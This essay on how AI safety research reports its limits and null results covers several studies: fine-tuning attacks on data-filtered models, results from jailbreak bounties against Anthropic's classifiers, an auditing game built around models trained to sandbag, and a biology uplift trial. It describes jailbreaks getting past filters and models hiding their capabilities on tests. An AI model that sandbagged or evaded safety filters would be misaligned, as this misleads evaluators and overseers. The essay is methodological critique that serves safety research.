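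More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another usually included three or four, partly to avoid admitting to more. Several admitted that they had played down limitations because reviewers value results that generalise. Participants also complained about page limits and didn't know which limitations to put first. Junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations, and advisers had told two of them that they listed too many.

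These interviews are good evidence of what some researchers fear, but Smith and Amershi's team didn't test whether reviewers punish candour. They recruited mostly through social media and their own contacts, and acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually open to discussing limitations. There is little evidence that the tool works. All four researchers in the final stage felt better prepared to write about their limitations, but nobody compared papers written with and without it.

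The participants also disagreed about whether to mention things they hadn't tested. One wanted researchers to make their "I don't knows" very explicit. Another objected that speculative warnings can do harm and last for decades without evidence, and gave the example of advice to pregnant women. This is a good objection to speculation such as "our detector may fail in other languages", but it is much weaker against a fact about the study, such as "we tested only English".

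### How far the attacks went in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether an open-weight model is harder to tamper with if it never learns dangerous material. They removed documents on certain biological topics from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They tested the models on "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is harmless in itself but related to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the same topics.

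In the abstract, O'Brien's team reports "substantial resistance" to fine-tuning attacks "on up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens", more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The attacks ended at 10,000 steps, after two passes through the data, and the team didn't find how much more training of this kind would defeat the safeguard. The abstract also includes a limit that the team did find, which is that the models can still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The team tested this with 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

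The rest of the boundary statement is spread through the paper.

| Part | What O'Brien and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Models | Text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters, less capable than other open models of that size and not trained to follow instructions |
| Access and budget | Full access to the weights; four fine-tuning runs; about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs |
| Data | Existing biology documents and questions, chosen as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones |
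| Judge | Multiple-choice scores, and a harder format in which the model can't compare the answers |
| Cost to normal use | No loss on standard tests of unrelated abilities, though removing so much data may have effects that such tests miss |
| Where testing stopped | 10,000 steps |
| Where it failed | When the prompt contained the information |

The row on judging covers a problem that could have undermined the study. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, while guessing scores 25%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, one kind of attack raised the filtered models' scores in the multiple-choice format but not in the harder format. The team suspects that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice questions.

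O'Brien's team acknowledge that 10,000 steps means little as a limit. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra would cost very little. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the benchmark and its documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. But they add that nobody understands well how the effort of building a dangerous dataset relates to the damage it can do. The most precise figure in the abstract therefore measures training steps, which attackers can get cheaply, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the training data they may lack.

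They also average over their four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one, as Qi and colleagues pointed out about earlier safeguards. They say different attacks would probably do better than theirs. They released the models, so anyone can continue testing them.

One important failure is missing from the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made the filtered models much worse at using dangerous passages in a prompt, which suggests that the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages. O'Brien's team report this in their introduction, but in the abstract they say only that the weakness to information in prompts demonstrates a need for several layers of defence.

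### The changing claim about Anthropic's filters

In the carefully worded abstract of the first paper on Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues write that nobody in more than 3,000 hours of testing found a universal jailbreak that could extract information "at a similar level of detail to an unguarded model across most target queries". They estimated the effort at between 3,242 and 7,417 hours, so "over 3,000" is the cautious end of the range.

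That claim depends heavily on its standard of detail. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, none answered more than five of the ten questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, but nine answered more than six with half the detail. If Sharma's team had lowered the standard to half the detail and kept the word "most", the claim would have been false. They disclose the nine reports and argue that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had mainly exploited the scoring. That may well be right, but it also means the judge was least reliable close to the boundary.

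Sharma's team excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because a deployment mistake had let participants see some text after the filter flagged it, which the team decided was not the classifiers' fault. The exclusion is reasonable for a claim about classifiers, but the abstract makes a claim about a guarded model, whose safeguards failed in this case. The abstract also omits that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and gives only the later filter's much lower rate.

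In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The Decoder (2025) reported that on 9 February Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, announced that someone had got through all eight questions, but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found". Four days later, Anthropic reported that four participants had got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case.

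The public test took an estimated 3,700 hours, which is within the range for the first one. The two tests were similar in length but came out differently, so hours alone are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. The conditions differed too. An automated grader gave the public much faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and Anthropic didn't update the filter during the week, though it could have in real use. The abstract described one prototype and one group of testers, so the result contradicts it only if it is read as a claim about the technique. Anthropic added the result, with its date, to the post that had announced the method.

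The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues covers four more filters. In the table, a jailbreak from the bounty programmes counts as universal if it gets the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For the public test, Anthropic applied its own contest rules.

| Filter and test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty programme | More than 3,000 hours | None |
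| Public test, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Separate input and output filters, bounty programme | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Filter that reads request and answer together, bounty programme | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage filter, bounty programme | 569,000 queries | None, but outside experts found some |
| Final filter | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |

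A few missing words can make a claim too broad, as happened with the two-stage filter. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues describe more than 560,000 queries against this filter and conclude that "no attack on this system" produced answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. In the January 2026 version, they use the same words about the final filter and report in a footnote that outside experts succeeded against the two-stage one. They may have written the earlier abstract before those experts succeeded. The phrase "no attack in our bounty programme" would have made the sentence true either way.

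The final filter had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions with half the detail. Testers found only one in 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, but most of the other filters received far more attempts. At the rate for the separate input and output filters, 0.019 per thousand, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average. If the discoveries were independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence therefore favours the final filter, but less strongly than the difference between the two rates suggests.

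In its post on the new system, Anthropic shortens the claim to "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". The word "yet" rightly makes this provisional, and the post gives the hours and attempts further down. But it also says a bug bounty found the one universal jailbreak against the first generation. That jailbreak came from the public test, and the bounty programme had found none. The mistake is small, but it merges two tests that had different questions, rules and results.

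The definition of "universal" has since become important outside research. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic still maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos. The company described the jailbreak behind a US government order restricting access to its models as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both statements may be accurate, but a jailbreak can evidently fall outside Anthropic's definition and still be serious enough for a government to act on.

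### Three abstracts for one detector

Suppose the 200 failed attacks in the imaginary paper were 20 campaigns of ten attempts each, and that the researchers also recorded the other details they needed. They could still write very different abstracts. Here is an overclaimed one:

> We introduce a robust deception detector for language models. In extensive red teaming, every attack failed. Our detector gives developers a reliable way to catch AI systems that lie.

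A bounded one is longer:

> We introduce a detector that flags false reports by two open-weight models (8 and 32 billion parameters) about changes they have made to files. In 20 campaigns of ten attempts each, all in English, attackers who knew the design but saw only the detector's verdicts got no false report past it. The same attackers beat a deliberately weakened version in 19 of 20 campaigns. We checked every report against a log of the model's actions. The detector also flags 2% of true reports. After we fine-tuned the larger model on harmless text, the detector missed 31 of 100 false reports. We did not test attackers who can see its scores.

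The researchers could also hedge until nothing is left:

> We explore an approach that may help detect some forms of deception in some language models. The attacks we considered were largely unsuccessful in our setting, but this may not hold for other models, attackers or contexts. No detector is perfectly robust.

The overclaimed version uses "robust" without specifying an attacker and extends a result about reports on files to lying in general. A developer might then use the detector on a fine-tuned model, where the researchers know it fails.

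With the bounded version, another team can tell what would count against the result. If they beat the detector in half of their campaigns under the same conditions, the result hasn't held up. A few successes would be less surprising, since 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% per campaign. If they beat it by using its scores, they have answered a question that the researchers left open. The abstract also distinguishes the limit the researchers observed, when the detector failed on a fine-tuned model, from the one they didn't test, which is attackers who can see the scores.

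The hedged version sounds more modest than the overclaimed one but is no more informative. It would still be true if 50 of the 200 attacks had succeeded, and it would describe almost any other detector equally well. It also obscures the favorable results, including the positive control and the low false alarm rate. Writers can check any cautious sentence by asking what result would have made it false.

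### Ritual and recipes

Asking researchers to report more limits could produce longer sections that nobody reads. Smith and Amershi's team cite a guide by Lingard and Watling that distinguishes three ways of writing about limitations: begging the reviewers' forgiveness, mentioning problems only to dismiss them, and reflecting on how they affect the findings. The first two are common, and a researcher can list a dozen true limitations in either way without helping readers decide what to believe.

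The best remedy is for the abstract to state the limit most likely to change what a reader does, as some biomedical journals and other venues already require. For *Deep Ignorance*, that limit is arguably that the models can use dangerous information given in a prompt, and O'Brien's team put it in the abstract. For the first Anthropic prototype, it was the refusal of 44% of traffic, since no company could sell such a system, but that figure appears only in the body of the paper. Including it in the abstract would have taken one sentence, so a page limit doesn't justify leaving it out. The other limits can go in a table near the results, where readers who want to repeat the test will look for them.

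Researchers who worry that a precise account of where a defence fails will help attackers can usually disclose the condition without the method of attack. In their footnote on the two-stage filter, for example, Cunningham's team disclose that the outside experts succeeded, but not what they typed. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that two attacks on the earlier filters damaged the model's own abilities, reducing its accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. A developer can use figures like these to judge how serious a weakness is, and an attacker learns little from them.

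This doesn't work when the condition reveals nearly the whole attack. If a filter fails on every request in one language, naming the language tells attackers exactly what to do. The researchers can tell the developer first and name the language once there is a fix. Until then, they can still report that they found an easy way past the filter and how often it worked. With an open-weight model, waiting for a fix may not be an option, because the fix won't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The researchers then have to decide whether the people relying on those copies need the warning more than attackers would benefit from it.

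## Reports that a safety method did not work

Suppose the researchers in the imaginary paper had found that their detector was no better than guessing. Their project would support the statement "We did not get it to work", but not the broader claim "It does not work". The broader claim also covers versions that other people might build with better data or more time, and one team's failure can't rule all of those out.

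As with a failed attack, a disappointing result is weak evidence unless the study would probably have found a benefit if the method had one. To make a negative finding informative, researchers can:

- make a fair attempt, which means tuning the method as carefully as its supporters would and choosing a task it could plausibly help with
- compare it with a competent baseline, a simpler alternative that somebody has tried hard to make work
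- include a positive control, here a case in which the method is known to help
- collect enough data to detect an effect of the size that matters
- explain the failure, so that others can judge whether a better version would avoid it

### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool in which they and many other researchers had invested heavily. An SAE rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then reconstructs the activations as $b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ belongs to one entry, or feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective:

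$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right].$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept the model uses, but the objective only rewards accuracy and sparsity. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the features against.

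The DeepMind team therefore tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. They expected a probe limited to a few readable features to work well on new prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

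The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did fit it, but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. In their summary, Smith and colleagues call this performance "distinctly worse", though in the detailed results they write that the gap was generally small with five or more features.

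The attempt was fair in most respects. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained some on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also disclosed that they had used the SAEs to improve the training data for the baseline, a linear probe. They had noticed from the SAE features that only the harmless training prompts included questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on these differences and done worse on new prompts.

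The linear probe's success also served as a control on the data, since it showed that the activations contained the information. But the probe scored 0.999, so the test could show that SAEs were worse or about as good, but could hardly have shown that they were better. The comparison was still informative, because the team had said in advance that they would be encouraged if a different method came close. They had no task on which SAEs were known to beat linear probes, so they couldn't check whether their procedure would detect such an advantage.

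Smith and colleagues couldn't explain the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) would struggle. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts, or represented accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

Even so, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They wrote that their own results did not justify this change on their own. They also relied on other teams' failures when using SAEs for probing, steering models and removing knowledge, and on the shortage of convincing successes. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour.

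### A larger test, objections and later work

In the broadest of the related studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks. They compared SAE probes with five kinds of ordinary probe when data was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and on eight tasks in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task using separate validation data, then measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved test scores. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Including SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data would be misleading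 when labels were wrong or prompts changed, so in those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one and found no advantage.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the improvements disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to succeed, so they are less likely to have given up too easily.

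The two studies agree but are not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both teams got their main results from SAEs for the same 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. However, Kantamneni's team also repeated its core tests on a Llama model.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiments didn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a probe may use. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE loses some information, so a linear probe on the original activations starts with an advantage.

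One of the DeepMind researchers replied that developers need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. This is a good answer for choosing a detection tool. Marks's objection is stronger on whether SAEs find real concepts, and the DeepMind team had admitted they were less sure that even an ideal SAE should win.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly. It compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values.

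| Test | Random version | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the ICML website also describes results on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This supports the explanation that SAEs miss the relevant concepts, at least if real activations resemble the artificial data.

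Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers need different evidence to show that a feature is readable, that the model uses it, and that it is useful for a task. They also trace part of the disagreement over usefulness to the choice of baselines. One earlier study had found that SAE classifiers did better than classifiers that read only the last token's activations. Kantamneni's team added a baseline that draws on the whole text, which greatly reduced the SAE classifiers' apparent benefit. Weak comparisons can also make SAEs look worse than they are. In a test of controlling a model's output language, a direct method scored 84.5 and an SAE method 42.3, but the two worked on different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

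Researchers have since used Kantamneni's 113 tasks to test new SAE designs, which lets them check whether the negative result still holds as SAEs improve. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but do only marginally better on these tasks.

### A game of hidden underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities would seem safer than it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team at UK AISI prepared five models and another tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, though some had harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

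The first team could switch off the underperformance, and had to show that each sandbagging model then scored at least 10 percentage points better on some test. This ensured that there was something to find. A practice game with simpler models served as a control on the investigators. They identified one of its two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest models.

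In the main game, the investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models and said they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They correctly accused Cedar and withdrew one false accusation, but they also withdrew their correct accusation against Oak, so they ended with two of the five classified correctly.

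Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance. Both counts are below what coin flips would average, but coin flips would also get at most one model right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. With so few models and a single team of investigators, the game can't provide an error rate, as they acknowledge. It does show that these methods can miss a sandbagging model and wrongly flag an honest one.

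| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Investigators found nothing suspicious about Cedar and a good deal about honest models |
| Prompting for better performance | Some honest models improved more than Cedar |
| Prompting for admissions | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more often than honest ones |
| Deception probes | Scores rose on Cedar, but false alarms elsewhere made them hard to trust |
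| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Performance rose sharply on Cedar, but sometimes on honest models too |
| Training on answers to other tests | Helped with Cedar, not with Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Neither sandbagging model improved |

After the game, the researchers tried three more methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Probes trained on sandbagging were about as useful as the deception probes. Adding noise to a model's weights sometimes improved its score whether or not it was sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have helped. Some SAE features looked suspicious in the sandbagging models, but the ordinary model they came from also had a prominent refusal-related feature during the tests.

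The investigators missed Oak in the second phase partly because they ran out of time. They never trained it on the kind of test where it underperformed. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, and they believe this result would have persuaded the investigators. The failure to catch Oak therefore doesn't show that this kind of training can't catch it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a method that works when everyone knows the answer may not have worked during the game.

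In the same experiments, training on a correct answer restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now, since a developer who only wants an accurate score doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging. They add that models which sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to restore. The models in these experiments may also have learned something closer to a reflex, the problem that complicates labels for deception detectors.

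### Novices in a laboratory

In the third case, the null result would be good news, because AI companies and governments worry that language models could help novices make biological weapons. The models do very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory.

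Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical help from language models in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model how a virus could be made from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

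The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power). At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

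Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that language models double those odds or make no difference. If the reader learns only that the result was not significant, the odds in favour of a doubling fall by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - 0.36}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.67,$$

where 0.05 is the chance of a false positive. The probability of a doubling falls from 50% to about 40%. The counts themselves, four against five, are somewhat more informative and bring it down to about 30%. If the trial had had 90% power to detect a doubling, the lack of significance alone would have brought it down to about 10%.

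Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis assumes that success on one task is informative about the others.

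The interval excludes a tripling of novices' success but not a doubling, so the result can reassure a government that would worry about language models only if they had the larger effect. Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by stating before a trial how large an effect would matter, then checking whether the interval excludes it.

The other results also fit both readings. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong's team tracked, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Yet people who used the models more did no better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

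The trial had no third group that worked with a human expert. If only about 6% of such a group had finished too, we would know that eight weeks was too short for almost any help to affect the primary outcome. The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, since participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But the models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

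Findings from computer-based work also limit how reassuring the result is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that language models gave novices substantial help on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats this study and Hong's trial as complementary. A novice may therefore get much better at planning without getting much better at carrying out the plan.

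### Disclosure and reception

The DeepMind team published their findings as an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. The post included failed variations, doubts and a change of plans that a conference paper might well have left out. A moderator of the forum LessWrong selected it for wider attention and praised both the negative results and the team's caution in drawing conclusions from them. The objections and replies appeared beneath the post.

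UK AISI released the models from its game so that other researchers could try again. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, the AISI models reported sandbagging more often than any models that don't sandbag, but they didn't identify their specific behaviour. The paper says that ten earlier methods "all failed to reliably identify the sandbaggers", which is defensible. It also says that existing methods had found no signal, which is wrong, because the investigators had caught Cedar by training it and the deception probes had also responded to it.

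Cooney and colleagues used the same models and found that asking a model directly about sandbagging can produce false admissions. They put 11 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama model from which Cedar and Oak were made, and it gave three false admissions. Without that control, they might have counted similar answers from Cedar or Oak as successful detections.

Hong's team registered their main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They also disclosed that two funders, including the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the design. But they reported the 36% power only in the discussion, and in the abstract they wrote that language models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Active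 Site, the organisation that ran the trial, emphasised "a positive trend" in its summary and greater success at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. The abstract alone would probably reassure a reader more than the summary alone.

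## What publication, careers and commerce reward

Suppose twenty teams independently test the same worthless filter, and each team's evaluation is fairly good, with an 80% chance of finding the weakness. About sixteen teams break the filter and move on without publishing. The other four or so find nothing wrong and write papers reporting that the filter withstood their attacks. These papers all reach the wrong conclusion, even though each describes its tests honestly.

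A reader who knows only the four papers will be badly misled. If the reader starts with a 20% probability that the filter is robust, four independent failed attacks with $w = 0.8$ raise it to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^4} \approx 99\%.$$

Suppose twenty teams attack a filter, sixteen break it, and only the four that fail publish papers. A calculation based on those papers leaves out the sixteen successful attacks, any one of which would have shown that the filter isn't robust. If the filter had been robust, all twenty teams would have failed and published. Four papers are therefore evidence for the filter's robustness if only four teams tried but evidence against it if twenty did, and readers usually can't find out how many tried.

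The distortion is milder when some defences work. Suppose 100 teams each test a different defence with the same kind of evaluation, which has a 20% chance of missing a weakness, and 20 of the defences are robust. All 20 pass, and so do about 16 of the other 80. If the teams write up only the passes, about 36 papers appear, and about 44% of them wrongly report that a defence is robust.

Failed attacks on published defences tend to go unreported, so a defence that attracts attacks may look weaker than it is. This doesn't cancel out the opposite bias in papers that introduce defences, because some defences are never attacked again and keep the reputation their first paper gave them.

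### Where null results disappear

To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of all the studies conducted, including the unpublished ones. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, as such a list. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers who win a competition. Reviewers vet every proposal, and TESS requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so poor design can't easily explain why a study remained unpublished.

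Franco and colleagues analysed 221 of the 249 studies conducted between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. According to the researchers' own descriptions, 41% of the studies had strong results, 37% had mixed results and 22% had null results. About 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null results.

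Most unpublished null results never reached an editor. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, but they wrote up nearly all the strong ones. Among the studies they did write up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the result and publication. Their rounded figures imply that about 57% of the written-up null results were published, against 63% of the strong ones. However, only about 17 null results were written up, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate bias among editors.

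Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

In 2008 and 2009, researchers submitted a fabricated report of a clinical trial to two orthopaedics journals. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of two versions, which differed only in whether the trial had found a benefit, and 210 returned reviews. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. Reviewers also seem to have read the null version more critically. They caught more of the deliberate errors in it (0.85 on average, against 0.41 in the positive version)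 and gave its methods a lower score (7.53 against 8.24), although the methods sections were identical.

Evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson et al., 2002) found no statistically significant difference between the publication rates of submitted manuscripts with positive and negative results. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, manuscripts with positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The interval is compatible with no preference, but also with nearly doubled odds.

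Reviewers' bias against null results looks real, at least in the two orthopaedics journals, where the gap in the experiment corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9. But reviewers only advise editors, and researchers probably submit the null results they have most confidence in. Much of the loss in TESS came from researchers who expected rejection and never submitted anything.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, checking the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

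Researchers chose their own format, so they may have used registered reports for hypotheses they doubted. Unwritten null results probably can't account for the whole gap. Suppose 44% of all results are positive and null results are published a third as often as positive ones, roughly as in TESS. About 70% of published results would then be positive. For that share to reach 96%, null results would have to be published only about a thirtieth as often.

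Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could explain part of the difference. A registered report commits researchers to a plan, so they have less room than in an ordinary paper to try several analyses and report the one that worked. Another comparison in psychology found a smaller gap, with hypotheses holding up in 64% of papers with a plan registered in advance, including registered reports, and 79% of papers without one.

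### What anyone has measured in machine learning

According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026), McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. In 93% of the articles, the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, a poor version of the traditional method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning almost always does better.

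A weak baseline in these articles, like a weak attack in a paper on a defence, is easy to beat and so makes the new method look better than it is. But research on equations for fluids is a small and unusual field, so the 79% figure can't be applied to AI safety.

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's significance and novelty, but use performance as a substitute because it is much easier to measure. The paper defines a negative result as a failure to reject the field's usual null hypothesis, that a new method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on the relevant problems.

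Improvements in benchmark scores can be mostly noise. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of machine learning competitions in which several winners' improvements were smaller than the random variation in the evaluation. A method can also score well on a benchmark without being useful. In a review of models for detecting or predicting the course of COVID-19, researchers found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the best 62 closely and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

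Karl and colleagues argue that rewarding performance discourages researchers from re-implementing old methods, since proposing a new one gives them a much better chance of publication. People who must publish regularly also avoid projects that might fail. When a project does fail and they don't report it, other teams waste time and computing power on the same idea. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a system that learns by trial and error but gets no feedback on its errors.

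Some negative results show that a new method fails to beat existing ones, and others show that an existing method is worse than people believed. Some researchers think the second kind is easier to publish. The discovery of adversarial examples was a result of that kind, and a whole field grew out of it. The same difference probably exists in AI safety, where a team whose new detector doesn't work has much less to offer a conference than a team that breaks a well-known defence.

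One objection to publishing more negative results is that a method may have failed only because of poor tuning or a coding mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings or carefully chosen data, and that reviewers should demand sound experiments either way. This is fair, although a claim that a method can't work still needs more support than a claim that it worked once. They admit frustration at having their own papers rejected for uncompetitive results. That doesn't weaken their argument, but they don't count how many negative results went unpublished.

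In the workshop paper *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) extend the concern to government. They write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, so policymakers see only part of the evidence and may choose ineffective policies. They too rely on experience in other sciences, and they give no figure for how often AI researchers publish negative results.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 AI safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback in training, 19 about understanding models' internal workings, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The review excludes unpublished research, which Delaney and colleagues call a potentially significant limitation. A count of published papers can't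 measure publication bias, because it doesn't show how many projects the companies started.

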